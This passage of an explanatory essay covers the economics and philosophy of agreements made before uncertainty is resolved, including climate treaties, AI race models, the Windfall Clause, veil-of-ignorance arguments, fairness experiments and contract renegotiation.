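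The treaty needs 17 members if the damage to each country is 0.0615, but only 8 if it is 0.1289. Learning that the problem is severe thus produces a small treaty, just when a large one would do the most good. Countries that know only the average of the two figures form a treaty of 11, which gives a higher expected total payoff than learning the damage first. When countries cared only about their average payoff, no learning was best in 87 percent of 500,000 simulated cases.

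This fell to 36 percent when the countries were moderately averse to risk, and to about 2 percent when they were strongly averse. Full learning was best in 62 percent of cases with moderate risk aversion and 92 percent with strong risk aversion. A risk-averse group that doesn't know the damage is willing to stop emitting with fewer members, so the stable early treaty shrinks towards 8 members. Risk aversion gave Ada and Ben a reason to sign before their coin toss, because one of them would win whatever the other lost. Here every country suffers the same damage, so they have little to insure one another against.

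Ulph and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may explain why governments took so long to reach a substantial climate agreement. This is speculative, because real governments differ greatly in what they stand to lose and the model leaves those differences out. But the simulations show that the simple rule of signing after learning the level and before learning the distribution can fail when news about the level changes who is willing to join.

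### Steps that nobody can take back

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that delaying an irreversible step has value even for a lone decision-maker, because it keeps open the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call this option value.

Suppose a government is considering a dam that will bring a net gain of 50 if the river carries enough water and a loss of 30 if it doesn't, with even odds. Building now has an expected value of 10, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. But a year of measurements would show whether there is enough water, and the delay would reduce the gain only from 50 to 46. If the government waits and builds only if there is enough water, the expected value is half of 46, or 23, which is 13 more than building now. Waiting is better as long as the delayed gain is above 20.

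The argument depends on the dam being permanent. If the government could remove it after bad news and recover all its money, building now would be worth 25 and there would be no reason to wait. Delay can also have irreversible effects, as when a country keeps emitting a gas that stays in the air for centuries. Kolstad notes that irreversibility can justify either more or less environmental protection today, depending on how people learn and what they can't undo.

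If two governments share the river, the measurements may also show which of them would get most of the water, and the other might then refuse to consent. They can avoid this by agreeing now on how to share the costs and the water, and then deciding next year whether to build.

### Knowing who is ahead in an AI race

Companies or states racing to build a powerful AI system can learn about distribution in a different sense, by finding out who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works without disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.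 Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the probability of disaster is

- 0 if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own
- 1/3 if each knows only its own
- 5/12 if both know both.

A team that knows neither team's capability gains nothing by reducing its safety. A reduction of 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but because it already wins half the time, the probability of disaster would rise by the same amount. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half its capability, so weak teams take the largest risks. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to 1.

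With capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8, the winner's safety is 0.95 if the capabilities are private. It falls to 0.1 if they are public, because the leader has to stop a close rival from overtaking it. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.3, publicity raises the winner's safety from 0.9 to 1. Publishing capabilities makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer, so it can raise or lower the overall risk. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the model's formulas give a risk of about 0.56 with private information and 0.42 with public information.

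Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a number called decisiveness to set how much a lead matters. At a decisiveness of 1, a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time, and at 6 it wins about 65 percent. When a small lead barely changes the odds of winning, even close rivals have less reason to cut corners. In one case the paper plots, with high enmity, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. No information is never riskier than private information.

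Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War races. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed publicly that the contest was close, and the United States sped up its own delayed satellite programme. In the missile race, by contrast, the Soviet Union exaggerated its strength and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By the time the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Cases picked to illustrate a model are weak evidence for it, but the second shows that a country that doesn't know its rival's capabilities may overestimate them.

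Companies that constantly test their own systems cannot realistically remain totally ignorant of what those systems can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy, which would leave each side knowing mainly its own capabilities. Disclosure would then probably reduce the danger, unless a small lead were enough to win, and it could also make a bargain possible. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries as a side payment in kind.

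### The Windfall Clause

Firms could also agree to share the prize before anyone knows who will win it. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, proposes that AI firms bind themselves to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become extreme, for example more than 1 percent of the world's economic output. Any particular firm is unlikely to earn that much, so the expected cost of signing early is low. The main aim was to share the wealth, but a smaller prize also gives firms less reason to cut corners to win it.

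*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' race. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. Suppose two firms have an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, and each values donated profits at 60 percent of profits it keeps. Without the clause, each firm's expected payoff is about 0.58 before it knows any capabilities. If both pledge all their profits, neither has a reason to take risks and each gets 0.6, so both would sign.

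A late clause can work too. If the leader turns out to be ahead by 0.25, its safety without a clause is only 0.5. Pledging 62.5 percent of the profits is enough to make full safety worthwhile, which raises the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75 and the other firm's from 0.25 to 0.56. Unlike the country that gained little from the climate treaty, both firms benefit from a late deal, because a disaster would hurt them equally. Bova and colleagues find that late clauses are often easier to agree on than early ones, and infer that firms that signed early would rarely want to withdraw.

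That inference looks too optimistic. In the same example, a leader ahead by more than 0.3 would get more than 0.6 without any clause, so it would want to withdraw from the full pledge. The lead is at least that large in about 72 percent of races. A leader ahead by 0.5 or more is already fully safe, so it wouldn't sign even a weaker clause offered late. The race would still be safe, but the profits would go unshared unless the early pledge could be enforced. According to Bova and colleagues, O'Keefe and colleagues recognized that a firm with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

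## Does a fair agreement stay fair once the outcome is known?

A firm that leaves the Windfall Clause after winning the race may simply want to keep its money. A harder case is a loser who admits that a deal was fair when everyone signed it but says it has since become unfair. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether this complaint has any merit.

Suppose Ada and Ben own neighbouring fields and work them together. Ada's field does well in a wet summer and Ben's in a dry one, and the two are equally likely. They can put all their work into the field that suits the weather, or divide it between the fields, but they cannot share the harvest afterwards. The table gives Ada's utility first.

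| | Wet summer | Dry summer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the better field | 8, 1 | 1, 8 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| Divide the work | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Before the summer, both want to work the better field, because each then expects 4.5. If the summer turns out wet, Ben gets 1 when he could have had 2. Ada won't agree to replace the deal, because she would get 2 instead of 8. Ben can only appeal to her conscience, or to a judge with the power to overrule her.

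The dispute is about deals in which people accept a risk of ending up unequal because each of them gets more on average. The even split that Ada and Ben signed before their coin toss didn't raise this difficulty, because it left them equal whoever won.

### Harsanyi and Rawls

The veil of ignorance, unlike the veil of uncertainty, is imaginary. People who know whether they are rich or poor ask what they would choose if they didn't know, so that self-interest can't bias the answer.

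Harsanyi proposed in 1953 that an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in the society. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the theorem he later made of this. The judge faces a lottery with a 1/n chance of taking each of n people's places, complete with that person's preferences. Harsanyi assumed that the judge's choices among lotteries satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which make choosing equivalent to maximizing expected utility. He also assumed that the judge, when imagining being a particular person, ranks things as that person does. The judge must then rank social arrangements by

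W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n,

where Uᵢ is the utility of person i. A judge who knows that the summer is wet, but might be either Ada or Ben, compares an average of 4.5 with an average of 2 and works Ada's field. On this view, Ben has no complaint.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls denied that ignorance justifies assuming equal probabilities. He argued that people who have no idea who they are would choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule known as maximin. Since 2 is more than 1, they would divide the work. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that Rawls meant the rule as a test for a society's basic institutions, so applying it to two farmers stretches it. But others have applied it much more widely, and it is the best-known way of putting the worst off first.

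Both answers have problems. Mongin and Pivato point out that any choice between lotteries reflects the chooser's own attitude to risk, so two equally impartial judges could disagree. If the judges may also replace equal probabilities with their own, each may reach a different verdict. It is also unclear who is choosing once the judge has given up all personal preferences. Rawls raised this objection against Harsanyi, although Rawls's own veil hides even more. Maximin would prefer 2 for everybody to 1.99 for one person and 800 for everyone else. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, examines a proposal by the philosopher Lara Buchak that ties the priority given to worse positions in society to the parties' attitude to risk within a single life.

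### Why toss a coin only once?

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to how Harsanyi's method evaluates lotteries. Suppose a mother has one treat that she can't divide, and two children who want it equally. The total utility is the same whether she gives it to her daughter or tosses a coin for it, so Harsanyi's rule treats the two options as equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the other child a fair chance.

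This seems right to most people, but it breaks one of the axioms. If giving the treat to the daughter is exactly as good as giving it to the son, then any lottery between the two should be just as good. Applying maximin to the result doesn't justify the coin toss, since one child ends up with nothing either way. The mother has to apply it to the children's expected utilities, which the coin makes equal.

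*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells a story by the economist Mark Machina in which a mother tosses a coin to decide whether her son or her daughter gets a treat, and the daughter wins. The son points out that his mother preferred a toss to simply giving his sister the treat, which is what she is now about to do. By her own preference, she should toss again. She replies that he has had his chance.

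Her answer is good, and economists have made it precise. *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (Fleurbaey, 2010) reports a proposal by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal that someone who cares about equal prospects should calculate them at one relevant moment and let later decisions depend on what has already happened. The mother's preference then stays the same throughout, because she wants one fair toss to decide which child gets the treat and a second toss adds nothing.

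People still have to decide when the chances should have been equal. With a coin, the relevant moment is obviously before the toss. But if Ada inherited the better soil, she could say that she and Ben had equal chances before they were born, so he has already had his fair chance. People who agree that one fair chance is enough can therefore still disagree about nearly every inequality that began with luck.

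### The timing effect

The same tension arises with Ada and Ben's fields, where there is no coin toss. Someone who applies maximin to their expected utilities before the weather is known will tell them to work the better field, because each then expects 4.5 instead of 2. A mixed plan, such as working Ada's field if it is wet but dividing the work if it is dry, gives Ada 5 and Ben 1.5, which is worse for Ben. Someone who applies maximin after the weather is known will tell them to divide the work. Someone who adds up the utilities will tell them to work the better field at both times, because it gives a total of 9 instead of 4 whether the summer is wet or dry.

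Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that this advantage belongs to utilitarian rules alone. Let S and T be the sets of utilities that the parties could achieve in two states of the world, which have probabilities p and 1 − p, and let F(S) be what a rule picks from S. If the parties wait, they expect pF(S) + (1 − p)F(T). If they settle on a plan beforehand, they choose from all the averages that they can form by pairing an outcome in S with an outcome in T. Timing makes no difference when

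F(pS + (1 − p)T) = pF(S) + (1 − p)F(T).

Myerson's first theorem is that any rule that always satisfies this condition, called linearity, and never passes up a change that would benefit everyone must be utilitarian. Such a rule maximizes the sum of people's utilities, possibly giving some people's more weight. A utilitarian rule satisfies linearity because adding up each person's average utility across states gives the same total as averaging the sums for each state, so the best plan contains the best choice for each state.

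Myerson's second theorem relaxes the equality to a weaker condition, concavity, which requires only that nobody ever expects to lose by settling early. If the rule's choice also stays the same when options it would not have picked are removed, the rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule gives everyone the same utility and makes it as high as possible. It satisfies concavity because whatever it would do later is also available as an early plan. If waiting would bring everyone *a* in one state and *b* in the other, planning can at least match the average of the two and may do better, as when it raises Ada and Ben from 2 to 4.5. Compromise rules, such as maximizing the product of the parties' gains, must sometimes leave somebody worse off for having agreed early.

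The theorems pose a problem for anyone who cares about how gains are divided between people. Unlike a utilitarian, an egalitarian has to decide whether to judge a deal before or after the outcome is known. Judging it before gives everybody better prospects, but only if the egalitarian is willing to let Ben get 1 when the summer is wet.

### Deciding as if one already knew

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that a benefactor should not be prepared to do this, and should choose the equal option from the start. In their example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. She can make only one of two medicines. One would leave both children with considerably impaired sight (a utility of 0.8). The other would give one child perfect sight (1) and leave the other severely impaired (0.65), and each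 child is equally likely to get the better result.

Under the *ex ante* Pareto principle, Teresa should choose whatever gives everyone the highest expected utility, which is the second medicine, at 0.825 for each child. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if she knew Bill would be the unlucky one, she would rightly choose the first medicine, because improving the position of the child who ends up worse off matters more than a somewhat larger gain to the other. The same would be true if she knew it would be Adam. She doesn't know which child will lose, but she knows she would choose the first medicine if she found out, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it irrational for her to choose the second.

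Teresa might tell the losing child that a guardian who cared only about him, and who knew what she knew, would have taken the gamble for him. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a guardian's ignorance is a poor justification. If Teresa had known all along that Bill would lose, she could hardly have defended herself by saying that his guardian hadn't known. An ideal guardian would have all the facts, and Teresa can be certain that the children's ideal guardians would disagree about the gamble.

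Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve object only to gambles that somebody is certain to lose, not to risk as such. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would want the gamble if she knew he would win it and the safe medicine if she knew he would lose. Her choice with full information would depend on the outcome, so she may go by his expected utility. The same is true if the children would win or lose together.

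Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's real example is the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision not to recommend routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harm slightly outweighed the expected benefit. Yet routine screening would have greatly helped the few with undetected cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for one patient should not recommend something that is bad for her on average. But they think public officials also have a duty to those who will end up worst off. Officials could, for example, use money from other services to make screening less burdensome.

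### Replies on behalf of the early agreement

Someone who agrees with Diamond can say that Teresa has left out the value of an equal chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's view allows for this. The losing child's chance of perfect sight is worth nothing to him once it has failed, but it remains true that he had it, so Teresa can include it in her description of the outcome. She then compares an outcome with two impaired children to one with a sighted child and a severely impaired child who had an equal chance of sight. If equal chances make up for unequal results enough, she should prefer the gamble whichever child loses, and full information is no longer an argument against it. The disagreement is then about how much a fair chance is worth, which no principle about information can settle.

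Another reply is that if Adam and Bill were adults and both wanted the gamble, Teresa would seem to have a reason to respect their autonomy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that Adam and Bill's wishes rest on incomplete information, and that autonomy covers only decisions people have a right to make, whereas the medicine belongs to Teresa. The first answer is too broad, since every contract about the future rests on incomplete information. The second seems sound, but it limits the case against the early deal, because Ada and Ben own their fields and their labour and so have a right to choose. That case is strongest when a benefactor or an official chooses, and much weaker when the parties are dividing what is already their own.

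Contractualists, who hold that an action is right if one can justify it to each person it affects, have argued over the same point. Those who take the *ex ante* view measure a person's complaint by the action's expected effect on that person, so a small risk of a large harm makes a small complaint. Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would reduce the complaint only for objective risk, which exists while the coin is in the air, and not for ignorance of how it has landed under a cup. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that the *ex ante* view cannot explain why people who foreseeably suffer harm from a risky but useful practice should receive compensation. This is a real gap, because paying the losers is often the natural way to keep a risky agreement and still answer their complaints.

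Whether an early deal is better for everyone may also depend on how we describe the people. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani imagines a doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to either of them, and half a dose is worth 4. If the doctor plans to give the whole dose to whoever arrives first, and doesn't know who that will be, Alice and Belinda each expect 5, which is better than the 4 they would get from sharing. But the doctor could equally well think of them as the first to arrive and the second to arrive. Under those descriptions, the first expects 10 and the second expects 0, so the plan is no longer better for both.

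Mahtani shows that one can nearly always find such rival descriptions. If a plan only has to be better for everyone under *some* description, the Pareto principle amounts to utilitarianism. One can describe each person as "whoever corresponds to this side of a die that has already landed". Each then has an equal chance of being anyone and expects the average utility, so the plan with the highest total is better for all of them. This is Harsanyi's argument in another form. Mahtani would rather require a plan to be better for everyone under *every* description. Ada and Ben's plan would fail that test, because it is bad for "whoever has the wrong field for the weather".

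This seems more damaging to a doctor or an official than to people making their own contract. People who sign an agreement on their own behalf do not need to ask how it looks for whoever turns out to be unlucky.

### What people do with the tickets

Andreoni and colleagues ran experiments to find out whether people judge fairness from before or after the outcome is known. Each of their 702 subjects, at the University of California, San Diego, divided 10 lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. A computer had already allotted another 10 tickets, often very unevenly. The family with the winning ticket received $10.

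Suppose the computer has given all its tickets to family A. Subjects who want equal chances will give all of theirs to family B. They then learn that the winning ticket is among the ones they handed out, but not which one it is. Family A's original tickets can no longer win, so a subject who still wants equal chances will move five of B's ten tickets to A. Andreoni and colleagues call this second stage *ex post*, although nobody yet knows the winner. Someone who plans to make both moves does not give the families equal chances at the outset. Family A has a 75 percent chance, because it wins whenever one of the computer's tickets is drawn and half the time when one of the subject's is.

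Subjects who chose before hearing anything mostly balanced the overall number of tickets. Subjects who chose after hearing that one of their own tickets had won were 34 percentage points less likely to do this and 35 points more likely to divide their own tickets equally. The same people switched back and forth between the two approaches as the experimenters changed the order of events.

They also reversed their own decisions. In one treatment, subjects who had chosen early were unexpectedly allowed to revise, and did so 68 percent of the time. Across the four main treatments, the most common pattern, at 44 percent of cases, was to balance the overall chances first and then divide the live tickets equally. In only 17 percent of cases did subjects do as Machina's mother did, balancing the chances and leaving them alone. Most people were not indifferent. When the experimenters offered to raise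 the prize to $15 if subjects gave all their tickets to the family they had favoured less, subjects refused almost half the time.

One possible explanation is that people care about each family's overall chances but can't trust themselves to stick to the plan. If so, they should want to commit in advance, as the smoker does by throwing away the cigarettes. Andreoni and colleagues therefore let 72 subjects, who had some practice revising, decide whether to give up the right to revise. The subjects chose to give it up about 40 percent of the time and to keep it about 30 percent, and otherwise said they didn't care.

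This is weaker support for the self-control explanation than it looks, because the subjects with the most reason to commit seldom chose to. Those who had twice switched during the practice rounds from equal overall chances to an equal division of live tickets chose commitment only 17 percent of the time, and asked for flexibility more than half the time. Those who had never revised chose commitment more than 65 percent of the time, perhaps to avoid entering the same answer twice. Another group had to give instructions in advance for what to do if one of their tickets won. Of these instructions, 57 percent divided those tickets equally and only 16 percent kept the overall chances equal.

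Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most of these people followed a simple rule, such as "treat the families equally", and applied it to whatever was still undecided. They saw no conflict between their two decisions, and some explained their revision by writing "Same as before". This reading fits the advance instructions especially well, since people with a self-control problem would have used them to protect their original plan. But some subjects probably did want protection from themselves, and Andreoni and colleagues allow for this. The subjects also had nothing of their own at stake, so the results apply better to judges and voters than to the parties to a deal.

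It still matters for agreements, because judges and voters can undo them. Andreoni and colleagues give the example of health insurance. A society might think it fair to offer everyone insurance at a reasonable price while they are healthy. Once some of those who declined have fallen ill, it may also think it fair to make insurers accept them on the same terms. If people expect this, they have less reason to buy insurance while they are well, and the original arrangement starts to fail.

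### A veil for choosing an AI's principles

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, proposed using the veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI systems. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, whose fields ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were human. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the players in the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the richest ones. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others did not.

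Participants who didn't know were more likely to choose help for the worst off. Their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high in the second study, which had 890 participants, and 2.2 times as high in the third study, where people played the harvest as a video game. Attitudes to risk predicted the choice poorly. Mentioning fairness when explaining the choice was a much better predictor, though people may also mention fairness to justify a choice they have already made. The ignorance in these studies was real, so strictly speaking they tested a veil of uncertainty.

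After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new random field, told them which one it was, and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off moved from a poor field to a rich one, so they stood to lose by repeating their choice. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to the principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field.

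This is encouraging, but the comparison favors the veil. People who knew they had a poor field and chose help for poor fields may have been helping themselves, which would explain why many switched when their luck changed. The extra round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by being consistent. In two smaller follow-up studies, Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people kept to their choice. In one, participants knew that the other players were programs. In the other, the principles had no descriptions, only the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no significant effect on the first choice either.

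Whether people kept to a principle depended heavily on which one they had chosen. Of those who had chosen the largest total harvest and then moved from a rich field to a poor one, only 29 percent stood by their choice if they had made it behind the veil, and 33 percent if they had not. Ada and Ben's plan to work the better field also requires whichever of them is unlucky to stand by the larger total harvest, so they would be unwise to rely on the loser's sense of fairness to keep the agreement in place.

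## What becomes of an early agreement that both sides can later change?

If Ben tried to leave the plan on his own, a court could hold him to it. But Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) point out in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that courts seldom stop two people from rewriting a contract when both want to. This freedom can leave both parties worse off because they foresee how they will use it, even though neither would agree to a change without expecting to gain.

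Dewatripont and Maskin give the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everybody would be happier without the test. But if the pupils expect her to cancel it, they may not study.

When a contract covers every circumstance, the freedom to change it can never help, because the parties could have written any change they would later welcome into the original. It can hurt, because the best plan at the start may include steps that both will want to skip when the time comes. (Contracts with gaps are different, since the parties may need to renegotiate to fill them.)

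### Paying for effort

An employer offers a worker 100 for success and 0 for failure. The worker's utility is the square root of the pay. Effort raises the probability of success from 0.4 to 0.8 but reduces the worker's utility by 2, and the employer cannot see whether the worker makes an effort. The worker's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 with effort and 0.4 × 10 = 4 without it, so the worker makes the effort.

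Once the worker has made the effort, but before anyone knows the result, risky pay can no longer affect the effort. The employer expects to pay 80. The worker's chance of getting 100 now has an expected utility of 8, the same as a sure 64. If they replace that chance with a sure 70, the employer saves 10 on average and the worker's utility rises to about 8.37, so both will agree to the change. But workers who foresee the change will get 70 whether or not they make the effort, so they have no reason to make it.

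An employer who expects the worker to shirk won't offer 70, though. A worker who has shirked values the risky pay only as much as a sure 16, so the employer would offer about 16. But a worker who expected such a low offer would do better to make the effort and turn the offer down. So neither certain effort nor certain shirking can be an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, showed that the worker in such a case randomizes between making the effort and shirking. With these numbers, the worker makes the effort with probability 3/4. The employer then offers a choice between a sure 36 and a milder gamble that pays 81 for success and 16 for failure. A worker who shirked takes the 36, for a utility of 6, while one who made the effort takes the gamble, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 − 2, also 6.

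The employer doesn't remove the rest of the risk because the worker may have shirked. Suppose the employer made the gamble less risky, paying 79.21 for success and 19.36 for failure. A worker who had made the effort would like it as much as before, and it would cost the employer 0.76 less on average. But a shirker would then prefer the gamble to the sure payment, unless the employer raised that payment to 38.44, which costs 2.44 more. When the probability of effort is 3/4, the expected saving is 0.57 and the expected extra cost is 0.61, so the employer doesn't change the offer. If the probability were 0.9, the change would save money on average, and a worker who expected it would shirk.

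Suppose success is worth 200 to the employer. The worker's utility is 6 in every row of this table.

| | Chance of effort | Chance of success | Average pay | Employer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 or 16, with no renegotiation possible | 1 | 0.8 | 68 | 92 |
| Renegotiation possible | 3/4 | 0.7 | 60 | 80 |
| A flat 36 | 0 | 0.4 | 36 | 44 |

So a binding promise never to renegotiate would be worth 12 to the employer, who could give part of that to the worker, and both are worse off without one.

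In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988) show that workers don't have to choose at random whether to work. If workers differ slightly in how much they dislike effort, and the employer can't tell them apart, about a quarter of them will shirk and the rest will work. They also find that an employer may want to overpay. Under the square-root assumption, richer workers are less eager to swap risky pay for safe pay, so the employer can sustain more effort. In this example, overpaying is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 1,280.

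The result also depends on who proposes the new terms. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, cites two later papers which find that the best fixed contract survives when the worker, rather than the employer, makes the offer. This is probably because asking for safe pay suggests that the worker has shirked.

### Agreements that nobody will want to replace

An agreement is renegotiation-proof if its parties would never later jointly want to replace it. The employer could have made the original contract renegotiation-proof by including in it the choice between a sure 36 and the milder gamble.

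Economists generalize this step as the renegotiation-proofness principle. If the parties can achieve an outcome with a contract they will later replace, they can also achieve it with one they will keep. If they would replace contract A with contract B, they could sign B at the start, and they would keep it. Any contract C that replaced B would have to be better for the proposer and no worse for the other side, but then the proposer would have chosen C when replacing A. Fudenberg and Tirole note that this argument relies on the employer making the offers. Where the principle holds, the parties only need to look for the best agreement among those that will last.

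The same principle applies when one side has private information. Dewatripont (1989), in *Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time*, studied labour contracts in which a firm's choices gradually reveal how profitable it is. Each revelation may give the parties a chance to renegotiate, so they have to consider how much the contract should lead the firm to reveal, and when.

In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988), Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole study this question for a seller and a buyer. Suppose the owner of a machine offers to rent it to one customer for two months. The customer values each month's use at 10 with probability 0.8, and at 4 otherwise, but only the customer knows which. An owner who could commit to a price of 10 a month would expect to earn 16. If they can renegotiate and the customer turns down the first month, the owner infers that the value is 4, and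 both gain by cutting the second month's price to 4. But then a customer who values the machine at 10 can also refuse the first month, rent it for 4 in the second, and gain 6.

The owner could prevent this by charging only 14 for the two months together, and would then expect 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 4 = 12. The owner does better if the first month reveals less about the customer's value. Suppose a customer with the high value pays 20 for both months with probability 5/6 and otherwise refuses at first. After a refusal, the chance that the value is 10 is 0.4, so the owner expects 4 whether the new price is 10 or 4, and can credibly keep it at 10. Waiting then gains the customer nothing. As with the worker, deliberately leaving a little uncertainty keeps the original terms in place. The owner expects about 14.67, less than 16 but well above 12.

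A long-term contract can be useful even if the parties can renegotiate it. In Hart and Tirole's model, as summarized in Liang's *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, a seller renting to a known customer earns the most with full commitment, less with a long-term contract open to renegotiation, and the least with a series of short contracts. Under short contracts, customers who reveal early that they value the good highly will be charged a high price from then on, so they try to hide it.

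In *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023) let a seller write a contract covering future periods and decide in each period whether to keep or replace it. They find that the seller's profit still stays clearly above the price a low-value buyer would pay. Economists had long expected a seller who can't commit, and can revise the price very often, to earn little more than that price.

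### Punishments that invite a fresh start

Many agreements last only because each side can punish the other later, since no court will enforce them. Suppose Ada and Ben share a ditch that needs cleaning every year. Their payoffs, with Ada's listed first, come from a prisoner's dilemma in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989).

| | Ben cleans | Ben skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cleans** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
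| **Ada skips** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In any single year, each does better by skipping, whatever the other does. They might therefore agree that if either ever skips, neither will clean again. This threat is credible by the usual standard of game theory, because once the punishment begins, neither would gain by cleaning alone. But each would then get 0 every year instead of the 2 they could get. After Ben skips, he can propose that they forget it and start again, and Ada would gain as much as he would. If he expects her to agree, he has no reason to clean.

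Farrell and Maskin proposed a test for such plans, and Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently proposed the same one in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*. A plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both players would want to swap for another situation the plan allows. Permanent neglect of the ditch fails this test because both players would rather go back to cleaning it.

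Another punishment passes. If Ben skips a year, he cleans the ditch alone the next year while Ada does nothing, and then they both go back to cleaning. Ada gets 3 in the punishment year instead of 2, so she doesn't want to forgive him. Ben accepts −1 because, if he refuses, he gets 0 that year and still has to clean alone the next. If next year's payoffs count δ times as much as this year's, Ben gains 1 by skipping and loses 3δ, so the punishment deters him as long as δ is at least 1/3. He is also willing to go through with the punishment if δ is at least 1/3.

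The threat of permanent neglect also works only if δ is at least 1/3, so Ada and Ben lose nothing by giving it up. Farrell and Maskin credit the economist Eric van Damme with showing this for the prisoner's dilemma, but warn that the game is unusual. In this game, Ada can hold Ben to the lowest payoff she could force on him while doing better herself.

Renegotiation restricts firms that compete on price more tightly. Suppose two such firms agree to charge the monopoly price and divide the profit. If they were patient enough and could not renegotiate, they could keep to any division that gave each of them some profit. If they can renegotiate, each needs at least about 32 percent. A firm with 80 percent could punish a rival that broke the agreement only by cutting its own price so far that it would rather forgive the rival and go back to earning 80 percent.

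The chance to renegotiate limits how the parties can divide the gains more than it limits cooperation. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that in almost every two-player game, patient enough players have an efficient plan that is weakly renegotiation-proof. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof about which payoffs weakly renegotiation-proof plans can achieve, and repairs it with slightly stricter conditions.

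The weak test also accepts some bad plans. If Ada and Ben plan never to clean the ditch, whatever happens, the plan passes because it contains nothing better for them to go back to. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a strong version, which also rejects a plan if it ever leaves both players worse off than another plan that passes the weak test would. But sometimes no plan meets that standard, as when two patient firms compete on price. Economists haven't agreed on a definition that falls between the two, and *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* instead models the renegotiation itself.

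*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) gives an example in which cooperation keeps breaking down. A lender doesn't care which of two projects a borrower invests in, but the borrower earns more from one of them. The lender can therefore punish a default by insisting on the project that is worse for the borrower, without losing anything itself. The more periods remain, the more the borrower has to lose, and the larger the loan can be. But the worse project can absorb only a limited amount of money. Once loans exceed that limit, insisting on it would mean lending less, which would hurt the lender too. Both sides would then be better off if the lender forgave the default, so the threat fails. One period earlier, the lender can offer only the small loan that a fixed outside penalty for default will secure. In a long enough relationship, loans therefore collapse at regular intervals.

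### Threats that harm both sides

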